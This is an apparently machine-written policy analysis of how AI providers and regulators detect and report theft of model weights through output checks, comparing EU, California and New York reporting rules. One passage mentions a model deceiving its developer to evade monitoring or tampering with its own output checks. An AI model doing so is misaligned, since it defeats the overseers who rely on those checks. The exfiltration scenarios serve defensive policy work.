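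Auditors also need a mix of skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. An output-check audit needs both, the former to judge the calibration and the latter to notice missing records.

Even a good auditor can't replace the provider's own monitoring. Desai describes a new service that retests AI agents every quarter, which is frequent for an audit, but in the worst case a thief could copy the illustrative 1 TB model through its outputs in a day. The auditor's job is to check that the provider's monitoring would detect the theft in time.

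### Clearance

Auditors can do most of an output-check audit without access to the weights, and cryptographic methods could eventually let them do all of it that way. An auditor who works inside the secure area still needs vetting, because a foreign government could recruit or blackmail them.

Through the National Industrial Security Program, the Pentagon already vets companies that handle classified information. A company that loses its facility clearance can't do classified work, and individuals who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. Lawmakers could create a similar program for firms that audit frontier developers, so that developers would no longer vet their own auditors.

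Such programmes are expensive, and according to Mitch and colleagues, many firms with fewer than 50 employees find them a serious obstacle to defence work. Small groups employ some of the researchers who best understand output verification, and a clearance rule might exclude these groups in favour of large firms that know less about it. A regulator could reduce the problem by clearing individuals and letting uncleared experts design the tests that cleared staff carry out.

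The same division of labour could help enforcers outside the federal government. The US generally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so an EU inspector can't count on getting one. The Commission could supply sealed test responses, have a cleared technician run them on site, and receive signed scores. It would have to trust the technician to run the test honestly, though a second technician from another organisation could repeat part of it.

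### Regulators as targets

A regulator that collected copies of the models it supervised would become a very attractive target for thieves. Suppose five developers each hold one model and have a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. On average, thieves would take 0.1 models a year. If an agency with the same 2% risk held copies of all five and lost them all in a single theft, the expected number of stolen models would double to 0.2 a year.

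There is little reason to assume that government agencies would protect model weights better than AI providers do. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from the FBI, according to Nextgov. Inspectors should therefore examine the weights where they are stored, without moving them.

An agency that holds no model weights can still be a target for theft. Under RAND's plan for government-enforced standards, developers would send the regulator vulnerability scans and quarterly reports on intrusion attempts and how long the developers took to detect and respond to them. Anyone who stole those files would learn which developer had unpatched flaws and which was slowest to notice an intruder. Alarm thresholds and leakage estimates are just as sensitive.

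The regulator doesn't need to keep most of this. Each developer could send a signed daily summary of less than a kilobyte, with the number of checks, the number of alarms and a hash of the full results. Inspectors could read the full results at the developer's site and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them. The regulator could delete details of a vulnerability once the developer had fixed it, and store each developer's files on a separate system. Inspectors would have to travel more, but the extra travel would be manageable because there are so few frontier developers.

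## What a provider must do when a check fails

An alarm from an output check is a statistical sign that some responses don't match the model the provider meant to run. Rinberg and colleagues advise treating these alarms as indicators, not proof of a break-in. A software bug, an update that changed the rounding, an unrecorded model change, or chance can set off the same alarm as theft.

Most alarms will probably have innocent causes. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each year of a real leak, a 95% chance of detecting it, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real leak is about 16%. If software faults also trigger the alarm about once every five years, that chance drops to about 4%. This is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but high enough to justify an urgent investigation when the model is valuable or dangerous.

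The pattern of mismatches can help distinguish a bug from an intrusion. A bug usually appears on every server that received the same update, while an intruder may control only a few machines. But an intruder could have altered the update, so mismatches on every server don't rule out theft.

A better test is to replay the flagged responses with the suspected cause in place. If the provider rebuilds the faulty update from approved code and gets the same tokens, the update explains the flagged responses. The provider shouldn't run this test with software copied from a suspect server, because the copy could include an intruder's changes and reproduce the leak exactly.

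### A graded response

Rinberg and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Slow down the affected accounts or machines, and verify customers' identities so that they can't simply open new accounts.
2. Isolate machines that repeatedly produce suspicious outputs, and examine their settings, code changes and access logs.
3. Have people review the case and contact the customers involved, who may have an innocent explanation and should be able to appeal.
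4. If related alarms appear on separate systems, bring in the incident-response team to trace the break-in by comparing users, processors and software versions.

This order suits a slow leak because the provider has time to be careful. If stealing the illustrative 1 TB model would take a year, about 2.7 GB leaks each day, so another 19 GB, or about 2% of the weights, would leak during a week's investigation. Slowing the affected machines to a tenth of their normal output would cut that to about 2 GB.

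This step-by-step response doesn't suit the fastest attack that Rinberg and colleagues describe, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. Isolating one server would keep only 100 MB from leaking. The provider should therefore limit the whole service automatically when related alarms occur on many servers, without waiting for the first three steps.

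The provider should isolate the machines and save the evidence before contacting customers, because one of them may be the thief's accomplice. It should also slow machines before it slows accounts, since an intruder on a server can use customers' traffic without their knowledge.

Evidence can disappear quickly. If the provider normally deletes most of its logs after a week, an alarm should stop the deletion of any logs related to it. Staff should disconnect a suspect server from the network but leave it running until they have copied its memory, which may hold traces that a restart would erase.

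### Holding responses back

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding each response until the verification server has checked it, and generating a new one if it fails. At their reported rate of 0.01% dangerous tokens, about one honest 500-token response in 20 would fail. That would be far too many if each failure raised an alarm, but here a false positive only makes the customer wait for a second attempt. The provider should make that attempt on a different server and limit the number of retries, because repeated attempts give an intruder more choices.

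The check would have to cover every response, though, instead of a small sample. Replays would add 20–33% to the computing needed to generate short texts, and more when prompts are long. Chat services usually show text as the model writes it, so customers would also notice the delay. At 50 tokens a second, someone who now sees the first words almost immediately would wait ten seconds for a 500-token response, plus the time for the replay.

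In return, holding responses back would prevent most of the data loss in the first few minutes of a fast theft. If a thief filled every response with stolen data and the provider completed its checks within ten minutes, about 7 GB, or 0.7% of the illustrative model, would otherwise escape before the first results arrived. Holding responses back wouldn't stop a slow leak whose tokens all pass the check.

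For an ordinary chat service, 0.7% of the weights doesn't seem worth a fifth more computing and a ten-second wait. Checking responses after sending them is the better default. After an alarm, the provider could hold back responses from the suspect servers only. If those were 1% of its machines, the extra computing would be around 0.3% at most. Holding back every response until it is checked makes more sense for overnight jobs, where nobody is waiting, and for systems that act on a response immediately, where one altered answer could do serious damage.

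### When an alarm becomes reportable

None of the three main reporting rules mentions output checks, so a provider has to decide when a failed check counts as an incident. The table lists what triggers a report of weight theft under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act.

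| Rule | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Unauthorised access to weights, or their transfer | Awareness that the model was involved | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |

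The EU code is by far the broadest. Its glossary includes access to the weights even if nobody copies them, so an intruder who took over an inference server would probably trigger the duty before sending out any data. The deadline is in calendar days, because the code uses the term "business days" where those apply.

The first report must cover the dates, the chain of events and the provider's response as far as the provider knows them, but the root cause analysis can come later. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

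The code also applies when a provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was causally linked to a breach. It is less clear whether the code applies when the provider only suspects that a breach occurred, which is the usual situation after an alarm.

A second weakness is that a provider could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident if it has hurt nobody. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include serious harm to property or the environment, and the code says that the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. The argument is poor, because the code lists weight exfiltration by name and a stolen model is plausibly a serious loss of property. Still, the Commission should settle the question. Its draft guidance (European Commission,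 2025) doesn't, because it leaves out incidents involving general-purpose models.

California's injury requirement excludes most thefts at the time the developer discovers them. It also weakens the state's emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to warn the authorities if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A weight theft that hasn't injured anyone isn't yet a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer wouldn't have to warn anyone that the thief was about to use the model in an attack. New York copied both provisions.

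Both laws require a report without an injury in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This might cover a model that tampered with its own output checks, but it would not cover a human thief who did the same.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. The statute uses the word "discovering", which supports that reading but does not state it explicitly. New York's "reasonable belief" is plainly a lower standard, but for weight theft the developer must also reasonably believe that somebody has been hurt.

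New York's legislature had passed a stronger version of the law in 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that this version covered theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. It also covered the critical failure of technical controls. The final text contains neither provision.

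### One alarm under three rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, after New York's Act has taken effect, a monitor flags responses from a group of servers at a developer that all three rules cover. On Wednesday, engineers find a fault in a recent update and suspect that it caused the mismatches, but it caused only some of them. On Tuesday 9 March, investigators confirm that an intruder has also been sending out pieces of the weights. In April, the developer learns that someone has used the stolen model in an attack that injured a person.

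| Date | What the developer knows | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The alarm has sounded | Due 6 March if a breach is already reasonably likely | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 3 March | A software fault may be the cause | No new deadline | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 9 March | Someone has stolen weights | Due 14 March | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 22 April | The theft has led to an injury | Add to the updates; separate 15-day deadline if the harm is serious | Due 7 May | Due 25 April |

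It is debatable whether the EU reporting clock starts on Monday. A single alarm with a 4% or 16% chance of being a theft hardly makes a breach "reasonably likely", but alarms on several unrelated servers might. If the clock did start on Monday, nothing in the code stops it because engineers have a less alarming explanation on Wednesday. A cautious developer would report by Saturday and say that the cause is uncertain.

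The theft is certain by 9 March, and the developer should notify the European Commission's AI Office by 14 March. It might not notify New York or California until the injury occurs. In that case, New York's deadline would fall 47 days after the developer confirmed the theft, and California's 59 days after. New York's shorter reporting period makes its deadline 12 days earlier, but the injury requirement delays notice to both states by much more than that.

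Under New York's 2025 version, the developer would probably have had to report the theft by 12 March if it could see that it increased the risk of critical harm.

### Where a provider could avoid finding out

The main danger comes on Wednesday, when the engineers have a plausible innocent explanation and a deeper investigation would take time and might create a duty to report. If they close the case, the provider may resume its normal deletion of logs. A provider that keeps logs for one week would then delete most of Monday's records on 8 March, the day before the investigators in this example confirmed the theft.

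The laws do little to prevent this. A California developer that stops looking may never "discover" anything. New York's test is better because it depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a developer can't escape it by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But the developer can still avoid learning the facts. The EU code requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents, which helps only after someone has recognised an incident.

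Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. A developer whose plan promises to investigate every alarm would have to do so, but a vaguer plan might not require it.

The injury requirement makes it even easier for a developer to remain ignorant. A thief runs the stolen model on other machines, where the developer has no logs. If somebody later uses it to attack a hospital, the developer may have no way to tell which model was involved and no reason to investigate.

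Employees are a partial safeguard. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of these incidents if they warn the state attorney general about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To determine which staff are covered, the law uses a wider definition of these incidents that includes thefts causing only property damage. A covered engineer who thought the company had closed a case too early could therefore warn the attorney general if they reasonably believed that closing it violated the company's published framework or created such a danger.

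### Starting the clock without punishing false alarms

The simplest amendment to either state law would delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury". Developers would then have to report every confirmed theft. But they would also have to report incidents such as an employee opening the wrong file, and an unexplained alarm might still go unreported. Separate reporting duties for alarms and thefts would be better.

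Providers need some protection if they are to report early. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A rule should state the protection in its own text. The following is one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

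When an output check raises an alarm, the provider must immediately preserve the related logs and machine records and limit what the affected servers can send out. It must investigate every alarm and may close an investigation only in one of two cases: an identified fault or change reproduces enough of the flagged responses on a trusted machine that the rest would not have raised an alarm, or the provider replays at least 12,000 other logged responses from the affected servers and finds no further sign of a leak. If the investigation is still open after 72 hours, the provider must send the regulator a notice giving the time of the alarm, the model and the steps taken so far, but it need not state a cause. The notice is not an admission, and the regulator must keep it confidential and must not penalise the provider for sending or withdrawing it. This does not protect a provider that knowingly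 gives false information or destroys records, or excuse a security failure that the regulator proves with other evidence. The provider must also report unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that it occurred, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. If the provider did not preserve the records, limit the servers' output or investigate as required, the regulator may assume that it had the grounds a proper investigation would have given it.

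Paragraph (2) lets an honest provider close an investigation on its own. Suppose the monitor flagged 40 responses and the faulty update reproduces 31 of them. The provider can close the investigation without telling anyone unless the other nine would have raised an alarm on their own. Option (b) covers alarms caused by chance, which no fault will reproduce. The 12,000 replays are about as many as the illustrative verification server runs in a normal day, and roughly enough to reveal a leak in 1% of responses.

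In the March example, the developer would have to notify the regulator by Thursday 4 March, because by then it only suspected the software fault and couldn't reproduce enough of the flagged responses. The regulator would receive this notice five days before anyone confirmed the theft, and a full report by 12 March.

Regulators should receive few mistaken notices. If six companies each ran one covered model and met the draft limit of a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, chance alone would produce about one false alarm every three years, and (2) would let the companies close most of those. Software faults would add mistaken notices only when engineers couldn't find the cause within three days.

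The last sentence of (4) will be the most controversial, because it lets a regulator penalise a company for something it didn't know. Without it, a provider that deleted its logs would be legally safer than one that kept them and found the thief. A provider can avoid the assumption by keeping its records and finishing the investigation.

New York may be able to adopt the notices in (3) fastest, because its new office might require them by regulation. (4) would be harder to adopt there, since the legislature deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. California would need a new statute for both.
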